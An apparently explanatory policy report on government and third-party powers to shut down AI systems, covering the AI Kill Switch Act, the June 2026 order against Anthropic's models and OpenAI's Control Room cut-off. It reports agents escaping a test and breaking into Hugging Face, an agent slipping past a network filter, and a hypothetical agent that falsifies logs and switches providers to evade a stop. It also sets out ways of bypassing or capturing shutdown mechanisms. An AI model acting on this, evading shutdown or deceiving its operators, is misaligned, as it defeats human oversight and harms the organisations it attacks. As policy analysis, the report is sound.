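# Outside override and shutdown powers over AI systems that the developer cannot remove

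## What an outside override power is and how one can be removed

An outside override power is the authority of someone other than an AI system's developer to change, limit, suspend or reverse what the system does against the developer's wishes. Shutdown is its strongest form. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that two congressmen brought the idea to the US Congress in July 2026 as the AI Kill Switch Act, after an OpenAI agent had broken out of a test. The company that runs an AI system may have both a motive and the means to remove such a power.

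A hypothetical company called Tarn has trained a large language model and sells the use of it, running the model in data centres rented from two cloud firms. A statute lets a national inspectorate have the model stopped if it finds that the model is taking part in an attack on computer networks. Tarn may object, but the stop goes ahead anyway.

Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers, called the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Running it, which engineers call inference, means computing an output from an input on specialised chips. Tarn's customers never receive the weights. They send requests over the internet to an interface and get answers back, so Tarn can cut them off at any time. A developer that publishes its weights (an open-weight release) loses this power, because anyone who downloads the file can run a copy without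 asking.

An agent is a model connected to a program that lets it use tools such as a browser, a file system or a company's accounts. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, points out that a model asked to send an email only outputs a request. No email is sent until the program with access to the account acts on that request. One can therefore stop an agent by revoking a password or closing a connection, without doing anything to the model's weights. Stopping the agent does not undo what it has already done, and tasks it has already scheduled may still run.

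### The parts of the power

In Tarn's case, the inspectorate is the holder, the party with the right to decide to use the override. The trigger is the event or finding that entitles the holder to act, here a finding of an attack. The executing party is the person, company or device that carries out the stop, which could be Tarn or either cloud firm. The statute also has to set a scope (how much stops) and a rule for restarting.

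Triggers cause trouble because the party that sees the danger often lacks the right to act on it. Perez recounts that after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refiners to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. With AI agents, the developer holds most of the evidence, and the system itself may be able to tamper with it. If an inspectorate learns of attacks only from Tarn's own logs, Tarn partly controls the trigger.

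Override powers vary widely in scope. Salesforce's MuleSoft unit sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account. Hardware overrides can cover anything from a single chip to a whole data centre. What stops may also differ from what the holder ordered. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, an order that Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, traced to export control law. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

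Drafters tend to neglect the rules for restarting a system. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven had binding stopping requirements, none of which fully specified when operation may resume. If the statute doesn't cover restarting, Tarn might restart an hour after complying, or the inspectorate might never let it restart.

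### Ordering a stop and controlling the means

The power to order a stop is different from control of the means of stopping. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, call whoever has technical control of a given switch its "intervention owner" and note that this need not be the developer. Tarn's inspectorate owns no switch, so somebody at Tarn or at a cloud firm has to act on its orders.

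Public stop powers in other industries are mostly of this kind, and they vary in strength. According to Perez, an inspector who finds an imminent danger under American workplace law cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to petition a court. The Clean Air Act gives the environmental regulator a stronger power. It can issue its own order, lasting up to sixty days, where a lawsuit is impracticable, but the order still relies on the recipient obeying it.

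With direct control, such as a device in the data centre that cut the model off, the inspectorate would not have to rely on Tarn's consent. It could also ignore Tarn's objections, including correct ones, and a forged command would work as well as a real one. There is some basis for worrying about forged commands. In a case that Perez cites, an agent shut itself down and deleted its files because it was told to by a stranger whose only credential was a display name copied from the owner.

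Limited evidence suggests that whether authority or technical means is missing depends on the type of case. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories code some 1,400 reports in a public database of AI harms. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 reports he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, cases of informational and economic harm, such as deepfakes and fraud, mostly lacked anyone with clear authority to order it, while cases involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked the technical capacity. Because language models did the coding and the database holds only reported incidents, the 80 percent is not a rate for AI systems at large. The split is still a reason for legislatures granting authority over agents to check that the technical means to stop them exist.

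### A developer's own emergency stop

Developers build emergency stops too, and the best documented are OpenAI's. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promised clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. Monitors would read a model's written reasoning as it works and page staff about dangerous actions. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In September, Axios quoted the company's longer-term goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues."

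The plan was soon tested in a real case on 20 September, when an agent in training got through a gap in a network filter and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. According to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026), an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* noted that there had also been confusion about whether to stop the run at all.

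In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central way to stop its research systems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* explains how it works. Every job obtains an identifier before it starts. Each time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model sends the identifier to a central service and refuses the request if someone has terminated the job. *Control Room*, OpenAI's account of the system, gives 35 seconds as the longest delay between a decision to stop and the end of output. If the central service fails or an attacker disables it, the software refuses every request until the service is working again. The check is in the software that runs the models because researchers write and rewrite the code of their own experiments, and a safeguard there would be easy to break. Control Room covers only research; models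 that serve customers have separate take-down systems, according to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*.

These are the company's own figures, and the 35 seconds start only once a person or a monitor has decided to use the cut-off. A fast cut-off would not have shortened any part of September's delay that came from indecision, and it does not help with problems that nobody detects. Axios reported that in Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring, half of 40 simulated attacks went unnoticed in all ten trials.

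OpenAI makes the decision, judges the evidence, carries out the stop on its own machines, and can rewrite the mechanism. An outside power could use the same machinery, but this would require changing who may send the termination command and who may alter the code that checks for it.

### Six ways to lose the power

In this report, a power is non-revocable if the developer cannot remove it alone. The term is weaker than it sounds, because somebody can nearly always remove the power. It therefore matters who can do so, how quickly, how much effort or money it takes, and how visible the removal is. A parliament would need months to repeal Tarn's statute and would do it in public, while an engineer might disable the cut-off in an afternoon, perhaps without anyone outside the building knowing.

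An outside override power can be removed openly by repealing or amending the statute that grants it. Tarn cannot vote in parliament, but it can lobby for a change, and the change need not abolish the power. If the statute now lets the inspectorate act on "reasonable grounds" and an amendment requires proof that harm has already occurred, the inspectorate would keep its power but could only use it too late to prevent that harm. An amendment could also keep the switch but change who holds it. Stan reports that Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the switch with the companies. If parliament rewrote Tarn's statute on that pattern, there would still be an emergency stop, but nobody outside Tarn would control it.

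Technical removal disables the means of using an override power without changing the law behind it. For example, Tarn's engineers could route some requests around the cut-off. The nearest industrial precedent was the work of attackers. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was built to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. Perez writes that it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Until someone triggers a stop mechanism, a broken one looks the same as a working one. Designs that refuse all requests when the stop mechanism fails, as Control Room does, expose a crude removal immediately, but they would miss a bypass that skips the mechanism entirely. According to Diario TI, OpenAI runs continuous sweeps for such tampering.

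Tarn could also refuse to comply, doing nothing when the inspectorate issues its order. Open defiance is quick and conspicuous, and it invites fines or arrests. Tarn would do better to comply slowly, by asking a court for a stay or claiming not to know which servers are involved. If the inspectorate directly controls the means of carrying out its order, Tarn cannot block the order by refusing or stalling, but has more reason to try technical removal.

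Tarn could also move the system out of reach by copying the weights to a data centre abroad, where the inspectorate's orders do not bind anyone, and serving its customers from there. This might take days if the hardware were already rented. Publishing the weights would go further and could not be reversed, but Tarn would be giving away its product. Part of the system may be out of reach from the start, since large models run across data centres in many countries and a company may not control all of them, as Stan notes.

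Capture of the holder is harder to see. The inspectorate keeps its statute and its working switch but comes to make the same decisions Tarn would. This can happen because its staff expect to work for Tarn later, because the minister who appoints its head owes Tarn a favour, or because it has no engineers of its own and believes what Tarn's engineers tell it. Capture takes years and leaves little trace, because each decision not to act can pass for sound judgement.

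The last route, disuse, needs no effort from Tarn. Disuse is the loss of a power in practice because nobody has exercised it, although it remains in law. Constitutional history documents it over long periods. Suppose the inspectorate issues no order for fifteen years, and the people at the cloud firms who knew the procedure leave. A first order would then look like an outrage rather than a routine act. People may also fail to use a stop even when they have a duty to use it. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation figure that only about 3 percent of unstable landing approaches end in the go-around that the rules require. Those pilots still have their authority, so this is failure to act rather than disuse, but disuse begins with a habit of not acting.

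Entrenchment, meaning any arrangement that makes a rule or power harder to remove than an ordinary one, usually protects against only one of these routes. Requiring a two-thirds majority for repeal would make it much harder for Tarn's lobbyists to get the override power repealed, but it wouldn't stop Tarn's engineers from disabling the override themselves.

### Why some want such a power and others fear it

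Supporters of outside override powers argue, as Perez does, that the party that profits from a system's continued operation may have no reason to interrupt it. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, cites the July incident, in which OpenAI's models operated unchecked on the internet for four days. Caution also costs money, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, at a time when Anthropic was saying that it had no need to slow down.

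Developers can stop themselves. After July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run, at what it called significant cost. But The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that in the week after OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August, their share of computing power fell by 59.2 percent while the allocation to other model classes rose by 17.2 percent. This shift is compatible with real caution about one dangerous model, though it also suggests a strong pull to keep going with the rest, which a company with less money might feel more.

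Opponents fear that the power to shut down an AI system is itself dangerous, a view put most bluntly in the Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). Even on a less extreme view, stopping a system can do harm. Perez, who favours stronger stopping powers, insists on weighing the risks of stopping too much and too little together. Suppose hospitals come to use Tarn's model to dispatch ambulances, and the inspectorate mistakes a security exercise for an attack and orders the model shut down. Under an ordinary statute, a minister or a court could reverse the order the same evening. If the drafters had put the inspectorate beyond the reach of ministers and courts to guard against Tarn's lobbyists, the ambulances would have to wait until the inspectorate admitted its mistake.

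## Government powers to order a developer to shut down a model

No American statute written for AI gives an official the power that the inspectorate has over Tarn. According to Perez, Congress has enacted no rules for stopping AI systems, and state AI laws require reporting, assessment and disclosure but don't let anyone halt a running model. H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would give such a power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks and infrastructure. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026.

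### Who the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The bill applies to a "covered entity" that runs "covered technology." An AI system is covered technology if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company is a covered entity if it operates such a system or a product built on one, offers it to others through an interface or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt.

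These conditions apply to operating a model, not training one. A software company that built a popular product on Tarn's model could receive an order even if it had trained nothing. The Act would not cover a laboratory that trained a dangerous model but sold no access to it or any other model. The wording of the revenue condition is also unclear about new models. Tarn might release its most capable model in June and claim that the government has no power over it until January at the earliest, because the model earned nothing the year before. The government would reply that revenue from Tarn's older large models counts too.

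### From incident to order

Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring covered companies to maintain, before anything went wrong, the technical ability to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving dependent services to an earlier version. If hospitals dispatched ambulances with Tarn's model, moving them to an earlier version would be much better than leaving them without one.

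The trigger for an emergency order is a "covered incident," which can be any of these:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down the system;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
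- a "loss-of-control scenario," in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of them counts if it happens during red-teaming (controlled attacks on a system to find its flaws) or "other structured testing."

A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, but the Secretary could act before receiving the report. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary could determine that an incident had occurred and order proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm its compliance. The Secretary would then have to verify that compliance, inspecting the site if necessary, and report to Congress.

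Suppose the Secretary orders Tarn to stop its model at noon on a Monday. Tarn has until noon on Wednesday to petition for reconsideration, and the model stays off in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't decide on the petition within five days, it counts as denied. Tarn also has 60 days from the date of the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review it. The bill neither suspends the order during that review nor forbids the court from suspending it.

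The bill sets no end date for a shutdown order and no conditions for restarting the model. An emergency order under the Clean Air Act lapses after sixty days, but an order under this bill would stay in force until the Secretary lifted it or a court set it aside.

### How the power could weaken

Under the bill before the U.S. Congress, the company would carry out the shutdown itself, and officials would rely on its confirmation and a later audit to learn whether the shutdown had worked. If Tarn's engineers had quietly bypassed their own cut-off, the government might find out only when it issued its first order. Interference with a shutdown instruction is itself a covered incident, and the wording is broad enough to include interference by employees as well as by the model, but the remedy is another order to the same company.

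A clause on minor violations makes this worse. If a technical defect causes a violation and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, the violation does not count. The clause has no exception for emergency orders, so a company whose shutdown switch failed when the order came could claim 30 days to fix it, though the drafters presumably had small faults in mind.

The Secretary can issue an emergency order only after finding that an incident "has occurred," but many events could qualify. The Secretary could act if a model hid an action from its monitors, even if nobody was hurt, and a "goal" that the developer did not intend could describe many ordinary malfunctions. This power does not cover a danger that has appeared only in testing. If Tarn's own tests showed that its model could design a pathogen, the Secretary would have no power to stop it. The bill uses the phrase "credible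 risk" only in describing the graduated measures that the Secretary may require companies to be able to take.

Coverage would also be easy to change, because the Secretary would have to update the definitions of covered entity and covered technology by rule every year. Annual updates make sense because computing gets cheaper, and a fixed $100 million threshold would gradually stop covering models as powerful as those it once covered. But the bill sets no minimum coverage, so a Secretary could exempt every company by raising the revenue threshold far enough. Tarn would need to persuade one department rather than both chambers of Congress, and it could try again each year. The change would at least be public, and opponents could challenge it in court.

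The fines would affect large and small companies very differently. An ordinary violation would cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. That is about $178 million a day, so the maximum fine for defiance would be about 11 percent of daily revenue. Any model that earns more than $7.3 billion a year brings in more each day than that fine. For a company that only just meets the $500 million threshold, the same fine would be more than fourteen times its daily revenue from the technology.

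The sum gives only a sense of scale, because the revenue figure is unconfirmed and revenue is not profit. Besides the fine, the Secretary can refer a violation to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court for relief. A company that defied an injunction would risk being held in contempt. For the largest developers, the threat of a court order probably matters more than the fine, but it takes longer to carry out, which helps a company that wants to delay.

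CISA would have to do most of the work, and it is unclear whether it could. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that in November Representative Josh Gottheimer urged Congress to make sure the agency had the staff, technology and money to help defend hospitals, water systems and power grids. Judging whether a frontier model had concealed its intentions would be an additional task, and the best experts on that work at the companies. The bill would also exempt what companies submit from freedom-of-information requests, which would protect trade secrets but make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the Secretary was being cautious or had been captured by the industry.

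### The incidents behind the bill

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors claim that the bill addresses the problems behind both the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the government's order against Anthropic's models that summer, but the bill's text casts doubt on both claims.

The bill may not cover the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, covered incidents have to occur outside structured testing, and OpenAI had not released the model. On the first point, the government could argue that the test does not meet the bill's definition of red-teaming, which requires a controlled environment, because hundreds of agents escaped. On the second, the bill defines covered technology by its development cost, regardless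 of whether anyone sells it, so a company that is covered because of one product might have to be able to stop its unreleased models as well. These are respectable arguments, but OpenAI could contest them in court, and the sponsors could remove the doubt by redrafting the two definitions.

Even with a clear definition, the Secretary would not have known in the first days whom to order or what to order them to do. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

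In Anthropic's case, the government feared what users might do with a model. Someone had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Under the bill, that would have been a covered incident only if the model's conduct had then killed ten people or done $100 million in damage, or if it had met one of the other definitions, which concern systems that evade control. The government acted under a different law, before any such harm occurred.

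### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Anthropic had built a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it released the model in two versions. It gave Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which it released to the public on 9 June, was the same model with classifiers that screened requests and diverted any that touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model.

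On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Within hours, the company had withdrawn both models from everyone.

The government published neither the letter nor its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations. These cover "technology" as well as goods, and they treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. They also let Commerce send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

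It is unsettled whether the regulations reach that far. A ban on exporting the weights would have fit them best, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer abroad sends a request, so such a ban would have affected foreign employees and hardly any users. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software over the internet. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests it thought existing law did not cover such access. Rozenshtein argues that to justify a complete ban on foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to keep dangerous outputs from foreign users.

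David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyberweapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, that the government had known of them before the release, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic did not reject the idea of a government power to order a shutdown, but it wanted any such power to rest on a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts," according to its statement as quoted by Perez.

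Access returned in stages, which officials and Anthropic worked out as they went. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated jailbreak and relaunched Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Perez sees this as a structured reopening, in which each step depended on evidence, and says that laws on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of process.

Rozenshtein accepts that the government had a plausible legal basis but objects that no standard governed its use. He also notes that the letter rested on contested technical facts. Anthropic had grounds to suspect a political motive, because the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities and the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the order as vindication in an earlier quarrel with the company. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should write a framework with meaningful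 standards and a defined process.

The order worked quickly as an outside override, but it stopped the models everywhere only because Anthropic could not identify foreign users. A routine improvement in customer records would let a developer check nationality, obey an identical letter, and keep serving every American.

The government also got OpenAI to delay the release of GPT-5.6 that summer without ordering it to. OpenAI complied under protest, although the request was backed only by voluntary agreements with the government's AI testing body. An executive order from earlier in June had expressly declined to authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Much of the government's present power over developers therefore depends on their choosing to comply, and a company could stop doing so at any time.

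### Other bills and foreign laws

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, has a broader trigger than Lieu's bill. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk." The Secretary could act before any incident and before the model is released, but the test is vaguer. A court can establish whether ten people died more easily than whether a catastrophe was imminent, and the imminence standard would be easier to stretch for a government that wanted to punish a company.

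Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would apply earlier still, before a model is released. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model for a 30-day review, which the government could extend by another 30 days. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, however, the developer could go ahead, so an understaffed agency could lose the power to block a release simply by falling behind. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, the model stays switched off if the Secretary fails to answer a petition.

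Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a shutdown mechanism in any advanced model sold in the United States. The company would control the mechanism, so the bill would not create an outside override, but a later law could give an official the right to use it. California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown," but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

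Most American proposals do not specify what happens to an engineer who disables a shutdown mechanism. An exception is the Human Control Over AI Act, which Representative Ro Khanna plans to introduce. According to Crowell & Moring, it would impose criminal penalties on employees who disable technical safeguards. A company may treat a fine as just another cost, but an engineer who might go to prison has a personal reason to refuse an instruction to bypass the mechanism.

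Article 93 of the EU AI Act already allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can first open a dialogue with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding. Although the Act calls this a request, a provider that fails to comply faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company that earned $65 billion in a year, 3 percent would be $1.95 billion. The American bill's maximum fine would reach that amount after about 98 days of noncompliance. Unlike a fixed sum, the percentage also keeps pace with the company's growth. As under the American bill, though, the provider has to carry out the shutdown itself.

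### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez's survey of forty AI governance instruments, including national laws and international and private instruments, found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None of the instruments fully explains how the parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve, or what the rules for restarting are. By that measure, the AI Kill Switch Act would be stronger than most, since it names who holds the shutdown power and requires the company to preserve weights and records, but it also leaves the rules for restarting incomplete.

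Existing binding provisions are often limited. A Korean statute provides for the "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, but only when an agency requests it. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure, and requires deployers to suspend use when they have reason to think there is a serious risk. Perez objects that these provisions do not specify who may order a suspension, what evidence is needed, or what conditions must be met before use resumes. His criticism concerns high-risk systems; for general-purpose models, Article 93 does at least name the Commission as the authority. Perez also compared the safety frameworks of leading developers and found that none provided for halting a model that was already running.

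Perez's incident study found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80 percent of 1,213 cases from the public AI Incident Database. Two language models independently coded each case for whether anyone had stopped the system, who had done so and, if nobody had, whether a stop would have been possible and what was missing. Perez fixed the coding protocol in advance, so he could not adjust the categories to suit the results.

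Authority was mostly missing in cases such as fraud and biased risk scoring, while technical capacity was mostly missing where vehicles, robots or agents did the harm. Stops also became more common as systems became more autonomous. Perez treats this trend as an early sign of the problem with agents, though it might also have arisen because a crashed vehicle is easier to notice than a biased score.

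The study has other limits besides its unrepresentative database. Two models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts. Incident reports may also lack the detail needed to judge whether somebody could have stopped a system, which is a judgement about something that did not happen. The broad pattern is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

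If the pattern is right, the AI Kill Switch Act's duty to maintain a working shutdown capability is more useful than its power to issue orders. The duty addresses the main gap in cases involving agents. The power addresses a lack of authority, which Perez found mainly in cases of fraud, deepfakes and bias. Few of those cases would reach the bill's threshold of ten deaths or $100 million. Perez would add an emergency power over the infrastructure that AI systems run on, so that stopping a system would not have to depend on the developer.

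### The argument over the Act

Supporters of the bill point out that no law guarantees that a company can shut down its own model. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compares the shutdown switch to brakes, which let cars go faster, and predicts that developers with reliable controls will win customers in riskier markets. The sponsors also cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, in which 86 percent of voters favoured requiring a shutdown capability. As the sponsors describe it, the poll covered the capability, not a cabinet secretary's right to order its use.

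Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the opposing case in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion. He also fears a "false baseline of safety," in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to exceed it. He argues that American law would not bind Chinese developers, so the burden would fall on their American rivals, and that a government switch over an information system invites abuse and raises free-speech problems. According to Reason, a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because it would have concentrated control of the network in the government.

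Thierer is largely right that a government order would be too slow in a fast-moving incident. The Hugging Face intrusion ended before anyone had identified its source, and consulting two other officials takes time. His objection applies less to the duty to maintain a shutdown capability, which lets a company act without waiting for the federal government. OpenAI's automatic stop failed during its September training incident, and a legal duty to keep it working would have given the company more reason to test it. A government order might also be useful in a slower case where a company knows its model is misbehaving but keeps it running because customers depend on it.

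The false-baseline argument assumes that companies now compete on safety and would stop if the law set a minimum. Some do compete this way, but a legal minimum doesn't stop companies from exceeding it, and Thierer offers no evidence that this one would. His point about foreign rivals also needs qualifying. The bill's definitions are not limited to American companies, so they would cover a Chinese developer with enough revenue from hosted access, although collecting a fine from it might prove impossible. The worry about abuse is harder to answer. The bill requires a specific finding and a report to Congress, and it allows court review. The government disclosed no specific finding to support the June order. But even under the bill, a Secretary acting in bad faith could still keep a model off for weeks before a court ruled.

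### Where the bills stand

None of these American bills has become law. Before Kennedy introduced his, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators of both parties expected no action on AI. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Mark Warner, a Democrat. On 16 September, Kennedy tried to speed his bill through the Senate by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul objected, and a single objection is enough to block such a request. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that Paul wanted a committee to study the matter first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

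As of late November, the AI Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill. His position has improved because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the chamber, according to Broadband Breakfast. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that Moran will co-chair a new House caucus on AI safety and that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, perhaps without Obernolte. One dispute is over state laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from adding new obligations on audits and incident reporting, while Trahan's revision would override only weaker state rules.

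AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) listed a required kill switch among the proposals under discussion on 4 December, but reported no consensus on which ideas would go into a final bill. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but they lack the two-thirds needed to override a veto. President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

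## Stopping a system through clouds, networks and electricity

An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would go to the company that operates the model, but a stop order could also go to the firms that own the machines. Either of Tarn's two cloud firms could suspend Tarn's account and turn off the machines it provides, even if Tarn's engineers had sabotaged their own cut-off. To avoid this, Tarn would have to find another provider or build its own data centres. Google already runs its models in its own data centres, so there is no separate cloud firm to receive such an order.

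### Where someone could step in

Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sort kill switches by "intervention level," from chips and buildings up to software and networks. At each level somebody has technical control, and a stop can be narrow or broad. Perez lists six sites at which someone could halt a running agent and names who usually controls each. For an online shop that runs an agent on Tarn's model, the two accounts combine as follows:

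| Level | Who controls it | Narrow stop | Broad stop | Side effects and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Tarn | Refuse the shop's requests | Refuse everyone's requests | Tarn's other customers may lose service; instructions already issued may still run |
| The agent's tools | The shop | Revoke one password | Revoke all the agent's access | Orders stall; the agent may try another tool |
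| The server running the agent's program | The shop or its cloud firm | Stop that program | Close the shop's cloud account | The shop's other software stops; the program can start again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Tarn and its cloud firms | Turn off one group of servers | Suspend Tarn's account | Tarn's other customers lose service; the agent's program keeps running |
| The network | Internet and data-centre companies | Block one address | Cut all of a data centre's connections | Other companies in the building go offline |
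| The chips | The data-centre operator, or a chip maker or regulator if the chips had built-in locks | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a whole data centre | Other users of the same hardware lose service |
| The power supply | The utility or data-centre operator | Cut power to one row of machines | Cut power to the site | Everyone in the building is affected; logs may be lost |

Which level to use depends on the incident. If a criminal misuses Tarn's model through an ordinary account, Tarn can block that account without affecting anyone else. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad stops at once. Whoever gives the order has to know where the activity comes from, which switch would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that switch, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

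Stopping the model does not necessarily stop the agent. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, points out that the program around a model can be as short as 20 or 30 lines of code and can run anywhere. If OpenAI cuts the program off, it can switch to a model from Anthropic, then to one in a private cloud, and finally to a Chinese one. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that the agent stops.

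Even if refusing service can't guarantee that the program stops, each refusal leaves it with fewer options, because it still needs a model, a server and working passwords. If the large providers told one another which accounts a rogue agent was using, it might have to use a weaker model. They would have to arrange to share that information in advance.

Any list of levels will also be incomplete. Perez notes that the agents in the July incident coordinated through a shared store of software components, which they were supposed to read but not modify. Closing that channel would have been a useful way to stop them, but no legal instrument in his survey covers it.

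### When the developer has no switch

Developers cannot shut down some AI systems at all. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, gives an example. A developer licenses a closed model to a mid-sized firm for private use. The firm fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, for commercial cyber operations. It runs the resulting agent in a colocation data centre, where many companies rent space for their computers.

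Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments that it presents as consulting fees. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing relationship, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach. It also gives the firm false logs, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

If the inspectorate ordered this developer to stop the agent, the developer could truthfully say that it had nothing to switch off. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or the hardware. Revoking the licence might make further use unlawful, but the machines would keep running. The firm could turn them off if it knew there was a problem, and so could the data centre's operator.

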